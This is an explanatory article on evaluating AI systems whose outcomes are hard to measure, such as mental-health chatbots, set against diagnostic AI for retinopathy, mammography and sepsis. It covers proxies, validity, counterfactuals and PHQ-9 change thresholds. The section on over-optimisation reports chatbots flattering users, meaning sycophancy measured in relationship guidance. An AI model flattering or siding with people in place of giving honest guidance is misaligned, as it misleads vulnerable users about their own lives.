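# Evaluating AI systems when outcomes are individual and hard to measure

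## What makes some AI outcomes hard to measure

Evaluating an AI system means finding out whether it does what people use it for. If the system diagnoses disease, an evaluator can usually compare its output with a correct answer. Psychological support has no correct answer, so much of the evaluator's work is deciding what should count as success.

### A photograph and a conversation

An AI system that reads retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy looks for damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. When the photograph is taken, the damage is either there or not. That fact is the ground truth, the correct answer against which an evaluator can check the system's output. Evaluators try to establish it with a reference standard, which is the best available procedure for doing so. Here it might be three specialists who grade each photograph separately and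 then resolve their disagreements through discussion, or a more detailed scan of the same eye. The specialists can be wrong, and a scan sometimes reveals swelling that a flat photograph does not show. Still, everyone agrees on what they are looking for, and a better procedure would bring them closer to it. The usual accuracy statistics all count agreements and disagreements with the reference standard.

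Developers build such a system by fitting it to thousands of photographs that have already been graded. The system can overfit, which means it learns peculiarities of the data or test used in development and performs worse elsewhere. For example, if most of the diseased eyes were photographed at one specialist clinic with its own camera, the system may treat that camera's colour cast as a sign of disease. The standard safeguard is a held-out set, which is data that developers use only to test the finished system. This test can reveal that a system has merely memorised its photographs, but it will not reveal reliance on the colour cast if the held-out photographs came from the same clinics. To detect that, developers need external validation, which is a test on people from a different study, clinic or population.

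Some chatbots talk with people in distress, whether they were built for therapy or are general assistants such as ChatGPT. The person who receives the support, from a human or an AI system, is the client. The conversation should improve something like depression or recovery. These are constructs, qualities that nobody can observe directly and that an evaluator must infer from indicators. The evaluator therefore measures a proxy outcome in place of the outcome that matters. Proxies include a questionnaire score, a clinician's rating of the transcript, and whether the client came back the next day. Coming back could mean that the chatbot helped, or that the client has started to depend on it.

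Many people now have such conversations. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots this way in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. Of the young people who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody.

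These counts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, Sandle (2026) reports a figure of nearly 3% for adolescents surveyed in England. RAND counted anyone who had sought advice or help from a chatbot when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", which includes much that a teenager might not call mental health support. Wording probably explains part of the gap, though the two surveys also differ in country and age range.

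Emergencies make up a small fraction of this use but still involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users when OpenAI published *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the earlier rate still held, that would be about 1.5 million people a week. The 2026 announcement also acknowledges that most evaluations had focused on emergencies, leaving a gap around ordinary concerns such as a difficult relationship, everyday stress or a friend in trouble.

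### Two clients with the same score

Marta and Colin, two invented clients, each use the same support system for eight weeks and fill in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, before and after. It has nine items about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. Both start at 16 (moderately severe) and finish at 9 (mild), just under the usual cut-off of 10 for probable depression.

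Marta came because she wanted to sleep and return to work. She now sleeps through most nights and is back at her job. Colin wanted to decide whether to leave his marriage. He feels less miserable but hasn't decided.

Marta's and Colin's scores both fell from 16 to 9, so their results look identical in a spreadsheet. Only one of the nine items covers sleep, which is what Marta asked for help with, so at most three of her seven points can come from better sleep. No item covers her job or Colin's decision. Colin's outcome is not necessarily a failure. He may now be well enough to decide, feeling better may have removed the pressure to decide at all, or waiting may be wise. The fall in his score is compatible with all three possibilities.

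### Four difficulties that one word covers

The word "subjective", often applied to therapy outcomes, covers at least four separate difficulties that call for different remedies. Some of them also affect diagnosis.

Some outcomes are hard to measure because they cannot be observed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, which treats AI evaluation as a social-science measurement problem, point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone agrees on. An evaluator can check a depression score only against other indirect measures. But fewer therapy outcomes are like this than it may seem. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish fundamentally unobservable outcomes from those that could be measured if not for practical barriers. Marta's mood is fundamentally unobservable, but an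 evaluator could find out whether she has returned to work by asking her or, with her consent, her employer.

This difficulty mostly does not arise in retinal diagnosis, because the damage is physical, but it affects other diagnoses, such as depression. Depression is a construct, and the reference standard for a system that diagnoses it is a clinical interview, in which a trained person also infers the condition from what the patient reports.

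People also want different things, whether or not those things are easy to observe. Marta's and Colin's aims differ, though both are easy to check. Depression, by contrast, is hard to observe, but nearly everyone who has it wants less of it. Wallach and colleagues describe the step at which differences in what people want get lost. Before measuring anything, an evaluator narrows a broad idea, the "background concept", into an explicit definition, the "systematised concept". Only then does the evaluator choose an instrument and collect measurements. If the evaluator narrows "recovery" to "fewer depressive symptoms", the definition leaves out Colin's marriage, and better questionnaire items won't fix that. The evaluator can instead use an individualised outcome, defined for a single person and usually based on that person's own goals or problems.

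Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Personal guidance is a wider category than emotional support, but a single symptom score would miss most of what these people came for. Diagnosing retinopathy doesn't involve this variety, because a given lesion is the same in every eye. Patients' wishes matter later, when they choose a treatment, or earlier, when a clinic decides how many false alarms it will accept to miss fewer cases.

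Outcomes also come late. Colin may take two years to decide and another five to know whether he chose well. Marta's sleep may worsen again in the spring. A study that stops at eight weeks has to treat the eight-week score as a surrogate outcome, a proxy that a trial uses to predict a treatment's effect on a later or more important outcome. Only a longer study can show whether the score predicts that effect well. Diagnosis has the same problem, though its accuracy figures can obscure it. The specialists' grade is ready within days, but the purpose of photographing retinas is to prevent blindness, which can take years to develop.

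The last difficulty is that nobody can see how the same person would have fared without the system. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better eight weeks later anyway. Statisticians write Y(1) for Marta's final score with the system and Y(0) for her final score without it. The system's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). The evaluator knows that Y(1) is 9 but will never know Y(0). The system lowered her score by five points if Y(0) is 14, but had no effect on it if Y(0) is also 9.

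Liu and colleagues use bail to explain the same problem. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has no chance to miss trial, so nobody learns what that defendant would have done if released. They note that data cannot show what would have happened to a particular individual without further assumptions, such as that the intervention never moves anyone's outcome in the wrong direction. A randomised trial solves part of this problem. It assigns people to the system or to a comparison by chance, which lets it estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across the group. But an average benefit of three points could mean that every client gains three, or that half gain eight and the other half lose two.

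Measuring the accuracy of a retinal system requires no comparison with what would have happened without it, because the disease was present or absent whatever the software did. This is the largest advantage diagnosis has, but it applies only to accuracy. Whether the system saves anyone's sight depends on what patients and doctors do with the result, and on what they would have done without it. A system can predict well and still bring little benefit. Liu and colleagues cite an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on pupils' success.

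### Three questions for the evaluator

When any of these systems gets a good result, an evaluator has to ask whether the measure is right, whether the result holds for new people, and whether it still holds after optimisation. A result can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is used to measure. Liu and colleagues retell a case from American healthcare that shows how an invalid measure can go unnoticed. An algorithm helped to select patients for a care programme, and an initial evaluation used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. By that measure, the algorithm looked well calibrated across racial groups. But Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. Researchers found large racial disparities when they used more direct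 measures of need. More cost data would not have helped, because it would have had the same distortion.

Liu and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. One is to check whether the conclusion holds across several different proxies, and the other is to work out how much it would change under other plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the target. For Marta and Colin, the first might mean looking at the depression score alongside days worked, progress on each client's stated goal, and the view of somebody who knows them. If all of these improve, the evidence is much stronger than if only the depression score fell. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure validated in one context needs to be checked again in another. A questionnaire that works well in a clinic, where a therapist reads the answers, may work less well inside an app.

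A measure also needs reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated or when another rater applies it. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether model responses in serious mental health situations were desirable or undesirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing between two labels by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians agreed more often than that, but not often enough for their judgments to serve as ground truth. Even perfect agreement would not prove validity, because a measure can give the same result every time and still omit something important, as Colin's score of 9 omits his marriage.

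The standard example of results failing to hold for new people comes from hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed system that alerts staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did badly in an external validation that Liu and colleagues describe. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Researchers could establish this because a patient either developed sepsis or did not. A therapy chatbot can fail on new people in the same way, but the failure is harder to detect. Its developers can hold back a set of conversations and confirm that the ratings stay high, but this shows only that the ratings generalise, not whether the clients got better.

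Some people's outcomes are also missing from the data. Liu and colleagues describe how a lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so testing an algorithm on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of how well it works for all applicants. Evaluating a chatbot using only clients who filled in the second questionnaire creates a similar problem, because those who gave up in week two may be the ones it served worst.

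Optimisation raises a different problem. Once developers have a proxy measure for an outcome, they train the next version of the system to score higher on it. If they take this too far, the proxy may keep rising while the outcome itself stops improving or gets worse. This over-optimisation is one form of what economists call Goodhart's law.

User approval is an obvious measure of good advice, but it may partly reflect flattery. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from chatbots called it somewhat or very helpful, and the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. Colin would probably enjoy talking to a system that took his side against his wife. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for this kind of excessive agreement, known as sycophancy, and found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships.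 The company then trained newer models against it, and the rate in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This improvement doesn't establish that people with troubled marriages now fare better, because the transcripts don't show what people did afterwards. Anthropic lists what good guidance is, and how to measure it, as open questions.

Over-optimisation is less of a risk for the retinal system. However far its developers push its agreement with the specialists, at worst it will reproduce the specialists' mistakes and overfit to the photographs, and testing it on photographs from another clinic would reveal the overfitting. A held-out test with new clients would not reveal over-optimisation of a chatbot, because if flattery earns high ratings from the people in the development data, it will very likely earn them from new clients too.

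## Diagnostic studies, where there is an answer to check

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a system's output for each patient with a reference standard. Researchers evaluated blood tests and scans this way long before AI, and the method needs little change for AI systems.

### How an accuracy study works

Before seeing any results, evaluators choose the reference standard and write down exactly what will count as disease. Otherwise they could pick whichever definition made the system look best. They then lock the system, so that nobody may retrain it or change its threshold (the score above which it reports disease) until the study is over. They recruit patients whose data were not used to develop it, preferably in the sort of clinic where doctors will use it, and give each patient both the system's test and the reference standard. Whoever carries out the reference standard must not know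 the system's result.

The remaining step is to count the system's correct results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Suppose 1,000 people are tested, 10% have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 90 | 180 |
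| Negative result | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test is positive for 90 of the 100 ill people and for 90 (10%) of the 900 healthy people, so only half of the 180 positive results are correct. This share is called the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 810 of 820, or about 99%.

Someone who has received a positive result mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, which depends on how common the disease is. If only 1% of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would find 9 of the 10 ill people and wrongly flag 99 healthy ones, so one positive result in twelve would be right.

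This happens with very good systems too. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a Google system that had screened about 600,000 people. For the most advanced stages of retinopathy, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%, far better than the test in the example. But only 3.7% of the gradable photographs showed disease that advanced, so the positive predictive value was 50.7%, almost the same as in the example. The system under-graded four patients with advanced disease but still rated them ill enough to refer.

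Developers can also trade sensitivity against specificity by moving the threshold, so readers can learn very little about a system from its sensitivity alone. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, none of which the developers had used for training. Sensitivity for retinopathy that warranted referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The system with the highest sensitivity also flagged 69.5% of the visits that needed no referral. That rate is understandable for triage, because the systems flagged any sign of retinopathy, however mild, and a flag would only send the photographs to a human grader. The same output would be useless as a final diagnosis.

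### The retinopathy trial and what followed

IDx-DR was the first system to complete the whole procedure and receive permission to diagnose on its own. Its trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Because the company that makes IDx-DR paid for the study, an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

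The reference standard used much better images than the system received. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote without seeing the system's output. Each patient also had a scan that shows swelling directly.

The system flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After adjusting the results, mainly because they had deliberately recruited extra high-risk people, the researchers put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. Both were above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that they had discussed with the US regulator, the FDA. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%, and the formal test only had to show that sensitivity was above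 75%.

Those figures cover 819 of the 900 people. Forty of the others had no complete reference grading, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Another 33 had photographs the system could not read, and ten of those 33 had the disease.

An almost identical version had scored 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to amateur photographers and a less selected group of patients, and also to the reference standard. The laboratory's weaker standard had made the system look better, because the experts had graded the same flat photographs that the system used and often could not see the swelling it missed.

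The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, making it the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that needed no clinician to interpret the image. Researchers have since tested many such systems outside the laboratory. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% "among gradable images". These figures exclude images the systems could not grade, which can be a large share. In India, Google's system could not grade about a fifth of all photographs, and about a third of the photographs from people over 60.

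Measuring accuracy also does not show whether patients act on the result. In the randomised ACCESS trial, which *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* summarises, young people with diabetes either had an autonomous AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or received a referral and some education. All of the first group completed an examination, against 22% of the second. Among those with abnormal results, 64% of the first group and 22% of the second then saw an eye-care provider. So the main gain came from offering the test at an appointment patients were already attending, but about a third of those in the AI group who needed follow-up still did not get it. These figures do not measure whether the young people kept more of their sight.

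### A randomised trial in mammography

The largest completed trial of diagnostic AI is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported or ordinary breast screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect cancer.

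In early results, radiologists using AI did 44% less screen reading and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers does not establish that screening has improved, so the researchers chose interval cancers as their primary outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. If AI finds dangerous cancers that radiologists used to miss, interval cancers should become rarer.

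The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. AusDoc's headline reported this as a 12% cut, but the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than an agreed margin of 20% (non-inferiority), and it narrowly succeeded. That result is still useful because the radiologists did far less reading, but it does not demonstrate that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

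Sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In screening, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which may be due to chance. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, and its value depends on how those cancers would have developed if they had not been found.

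Interval cancers are a surrogate outcome for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count. A larger trial now under way in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Failures that new hospitals exposed

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in one external validation, but its performance varied between sites. Researchers usually summarise the performance of such a model with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of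 Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external validations.

One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's measured accuracy could partly reflect the doctor's own judgment. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed some of these problems and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. It outperformed the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The AUCs barely fell when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

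It is still far from a dependable alarm. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The analysis also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic recommends ignoring scores that early. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

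Chest X-rays provide the classic real example of the colour-cast problem, in which a model learns the wrong thing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. A network could also identify which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so a pneumonia model could do well by recognising the source. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The pneumonia model reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

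Diagnostic systems can still perform much worse on new populations. *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* (2024) tested a system for detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, that was developed on photographs of Chinese patients. Its sensitivity for cases that warranted referral was 95.6% in the original population and 33.3% in a British one. Differences in eye anatomy may explain part of the fall. But specificity rose from 92.0% to 97.4%, which suggests that the threshold may also have been wrong for the new patients. A hospital could adjust the threshold fairly easily, but the model would need retraining if it could not recognise the disease in British eyes.

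### How firm is the ground truth?

So far the reference standard has mostly played the part of the correct answer. It deserves some suspicion.

Specialists disagree about diagnoses. Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that human graders miss 11% of cases of mild retinopathy and 2% to 4% of cases that warrant referral. They describe their own reference standard, the final human grade, as "not an absolute ground truth". Brant and colleagues calculated the 97% sensitivity using only photographs on which all three graders eventually reached a consensus. This makes the reference standard more trustworthy but probably removes some of the hardest cases.

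Even when graders agree with each other, a system's measured accuracy depends on the grading scheme they use. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a test of the IDx-DR software on patients in Dutch diabetes care. Its sensitivity for retinopathy that warranted referral was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. The software and the eyes were the same, but the two schemes set different thresholds for referral.

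Sepsis has the same problem, because American hospitals work with three established definitions, one mainly for research, one for reporting hospital quality and one for public health surveillance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and the same predictions from the second version of Epic's model. Depending on the definition, sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 1.2% or 2.0% of encounters, and the AUC was 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85. More data will not settle which AUC is right, because that depends on what a hospital wants the alarm for.

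A different weakness appears when only some patients get the definitive test. In the London programme, a second person checks every set of photographs in which the first grader sees any retinopathy, but only 10% of those in which the first grader sees none. If the first grader overlooks a lesion, the programme will usually record a healthy eye. An AI system that spots the lesion is then scored as giving a false positive, and the first grader as giving a true negative. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their comparison between AI systems and first graders in the graders' favour.

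Mammography has a bigger version of this gap, because a woman with a clear mammogram normally has no further test. A missed cancer is counted only if doctors diagnose it later. The ScreenTrustMRI trial used AI to pick out women who had a clear mammogram but still seemed to be at high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. This is good evidence that a clear mammogram does not reliably rule out cancer in these women. It also means that an accuracy study that treated every clear mammogram as a healthy breast would overstate sensitivity.

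The hardest case is a correct diagnosis that does not help the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman who learns of one may have surgery she did not need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. A biopsy will confirm that the cancer is there, so it cannot detect overdiagnosis, and an accuracy study will count the diagnosis as a success.

Overdiagnosis could account for some of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI. Some evidence suggests that the share is not large, since sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. But two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish cancers that AI found early from those that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds might help distinguish them. If AI only found the extra cancers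 earlier, the number found in the ordinary screening group should eventually catch up. A persistent excess would mean that at least some of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

### Psychiatric diagnosis, between the poles

Psychiatric diagnosis has written criteria, as retinopathy grading does, but there is no lesion to photograph. The American manual, the DSM, lists the symptoms of each disorder and how many a patient must have. A clinician then decides from an interview which symptoms the patient has.

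The usual way to find out how well this works is to send the same patient to two clinicians and compare their diagnoses. Raw agreement would be misleading, since two clinicians who rarely diagnosed anything would agree most of the time. Researchers therefore use kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most it could have exceeded chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

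*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart. Kappa measures their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

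The kappa of 0.28 for depression is surprisingly low for such a common diagnosis. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, they would agree on 58% of patients by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they actually agreed on about 70%. The review that covers the Dutch test reports a much higher kappa of 0.82 for agreement between the Spanish retinopathy tool NaIA-RD and ophthalmologists about referable cases. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, because kappa depends on how common a condition is.

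This disagreement limits what an accuracy study can show. An AI system that reproduced the first clinician's depression diagnoses perfectly would appear to be wrong about 30% of patients when checked against the second clinician. A system that scored much higher might be better at diagnosis, or it might have picked up the second clinician's habits.

Developers often avoid the problem by using a questionnaire as the reference standard. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on transcripts of interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. Each model estimated how severe each person's PTSD was, and the researchers compared the estimate with the person's own score on a standard symptom checklist. Models generally did better when the researchers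 explained what the checklist measured or who the participants were, but asking them to reason step by step had mixed effects.

Two expert human raters also read 187 of the transcripts. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the participants' own scores, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the scores.) GPT-5 was better than the experts at predicting how people fill in a checklist, but this does not show that it is better at recognising PTSD.

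The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, so they were evidently picking up something consistent in the transcripts that differed from what participants reported. They may have shared a mistaken idea of how PTSD sounds, or some participants may have understated their symptoms on the checklist and the experts noticed. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

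Kaliosis and colleagues looked for evidence beyond the checklist, as evaluators should when no single reference is good enough. GPT-5's estimates tracked PTSD diagnoses in medical records (AUC 0.75) better than diagnoses of depression (0.69) or anxiety (0.64), so the model was not just detecting general distress. The estimates also predicted the cost of each person's mental healthcare about a year later, with a correlation of 0.27. That correlation fell to 0.09 after the researchers accounted for the checklist score, so the estimates added little to what the checklist already provided. Cost is also a poor stand-in for need, as seen with the American care-programme algorithm, and Kaliosis and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

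They also caution that the models might perform differently against a formal diagnosis by an interviewer. That comparison would be worthwhile, particularly for PTSD, where clinicians agree with each other fairly well. It would help much less for depression. When a language model's assessment of depression differs from a clinician's, the next step is to ask another clinician, whereas a better scan can usually show whether a retinal system or its graders were right about swelling.

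## Studies of symptom questionnaires as outcome measures

Clinicians often disagree about who is depressed, so to find out whether a treatment worked, researchers usually ask the clients. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh (2022), in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, report that drug studies mostly use an observer's ratings, while studies of behavioural treatments mostly use questionnaires that clients fill in themselves, most commonly the PHQ-9. Researchers who test AI therapy also use the PHQ-9, as in *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety.

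### From nine answers to one number

In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) turned each of the nine symptoms of depression in the American diagnostic manual into a question. The symptoms are loss of interest, low mood, poor or excessive sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feeling like a failure, poor concentration, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Clients mark whether each problem has "bothered" them not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3).

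Adding up the answers gives every item the same weight. Thoughts of suicide nearly every day add three points, the same as poor appetite nearly every day. Two people can both score 12 with no symptoms in common if each has four symptoms nearly every day.

Kroenke and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 6,000 patients in American clinics. A mental health professional who did not know the scores interviewed 580 of them by telephone within 48 hours, so this part was an ordinary accuracy study. A score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for major depression. But only 41 of the 580 had major depression, so of the 103 people who scored 10 or more, 36 had it. About half of the other 67 had a milder depressive disorder.

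Those are respectable results for a screening test, but the score on an outcome measure has to change when the client's condition does. Kroenke and colleagues did not follow anyone through treatment, which they called the major limitation of their study. They said longer studies would have to establish whether the score responds to change.

### The case for a common measure

A good reason to use the PHQ-9 is that it is widely used. If scores fall six points on one scale in one chatbot trial and nine points on a different scale in another, readers can't tell which chatbot helped more. In *Common Measures for National Institute of Mental Health Funded Research*, Barch, Gotlib and colleagues (2016) see the variety of measures as a sign of a creative field, but say it makes combining data across studies difficult and sometimes impossible.

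Several research funders now ask for a shared set of questionnaires that includes the PHQ-9. In its policy *Common metrics in mental health research*, the British charity Wellcome requires researchers to report the answer to each item so that others can compare studies in detail. Researchers may add as many other measures as they like. Canada's health research funder, CIHR, is piloting a similar set, described in *Common Measures in Mental Health Research*, and lets teams opt out.

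The PHQ-9 is also free, and clients can fill it in on a phone. The Hamilton scale, the traditional standard in drug trials, takes a trained clinician 15 to 30 minutes. That difference matters most to health services, which can give a short questionnaire at every session.

England's public talking-therapy service collects symptom scores at every session. According to NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual*, updated in 2024, most services used to measure symptoms only at the start and end of therapy. Many clients left early without giving a final score, and they tended to have done less well, so services overestimated how much they were helping. With scores from every session, services can nearly always use the last one recorded, and the service now has outcome data for 98.5% of people who complete a course of at least two sessions. This figure excludes anyone who left after the first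 session. An AI system could collect scores just as often, and its developers would have the same reason to, since people can abandon an app even more easily than a therapist.

A common measure also makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the results. Fried and colleagues cite a review of 30 trials of treatments for adolescent depression that used 19 different primary outcome measures. Another review, of 29 such trials, found 47 definitions of remission. Most of these choices may have been innocent, but the freedom to choose makes false positives more likely. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test it on five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Depression scales overlap, so the chance would be lower in practice, but still well above 5%.

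A shared questionnaire only partly solves this. Wellcome does not require researchers to make it their primary outcome, so they still have to name that outcome in advance. But the policy ensures that when researchers report a good result on an unusual scale, readers can also look up the result on the shared one.

### How far a score has to fall

Decades of use have also given researchers a good idea of how much PHQ-9 scores vary by accident. People misremember their fortnight or fill in the form after a bad morning. To decide whether one person's score has changed by more than this, evaluators calculate a threshold for reliable change:

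threshold = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread across people. If the SD is 5 points and reliability is 0.85, then 15% of the variance in scores is error, and the typical error in a single score is 5 × √0.15, or about 1.9 points. A change score combines the errors of two scores, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or about 2.7 points. Error alone will stay within 1.96 times that amount, or about 5.4 points, 95% of the time. Because PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, a score must fall by at least 6 points for the change to exceed measurement error by this standard.

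The answer depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Kroenke and colleagues reported a reliability of up to 0.89 for how consistently people answer the nine items at one sitting, and a correlation of 0.84 between two administrations within 48 hours. With an SD of 5, these give thresholds of 4.6 and 5.5 points, so a five-point fall counts as reliable only if the 0.89 figure is used. The 0.84 figure is more suitable for studying change because it includes some of the ordinary variation between occasions.

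The NHS requires a drop of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 to count a client as reliably improved, while *Depression and Anxiety Outcomes in a Technology-Enabled Psychotherapy Practice* required 5. A client whose score fell from 16 to 11 would therefore meet the study's threshold but not the NHS's. The newest evidence favours the NHS threshold. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) pooled individual data from many studies in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, and GMJ News' *New Thresholds for Detecting Real Depression Symptom Change* (2026) reports their threshold as 5.72 points, based on more than 94,000 patients.

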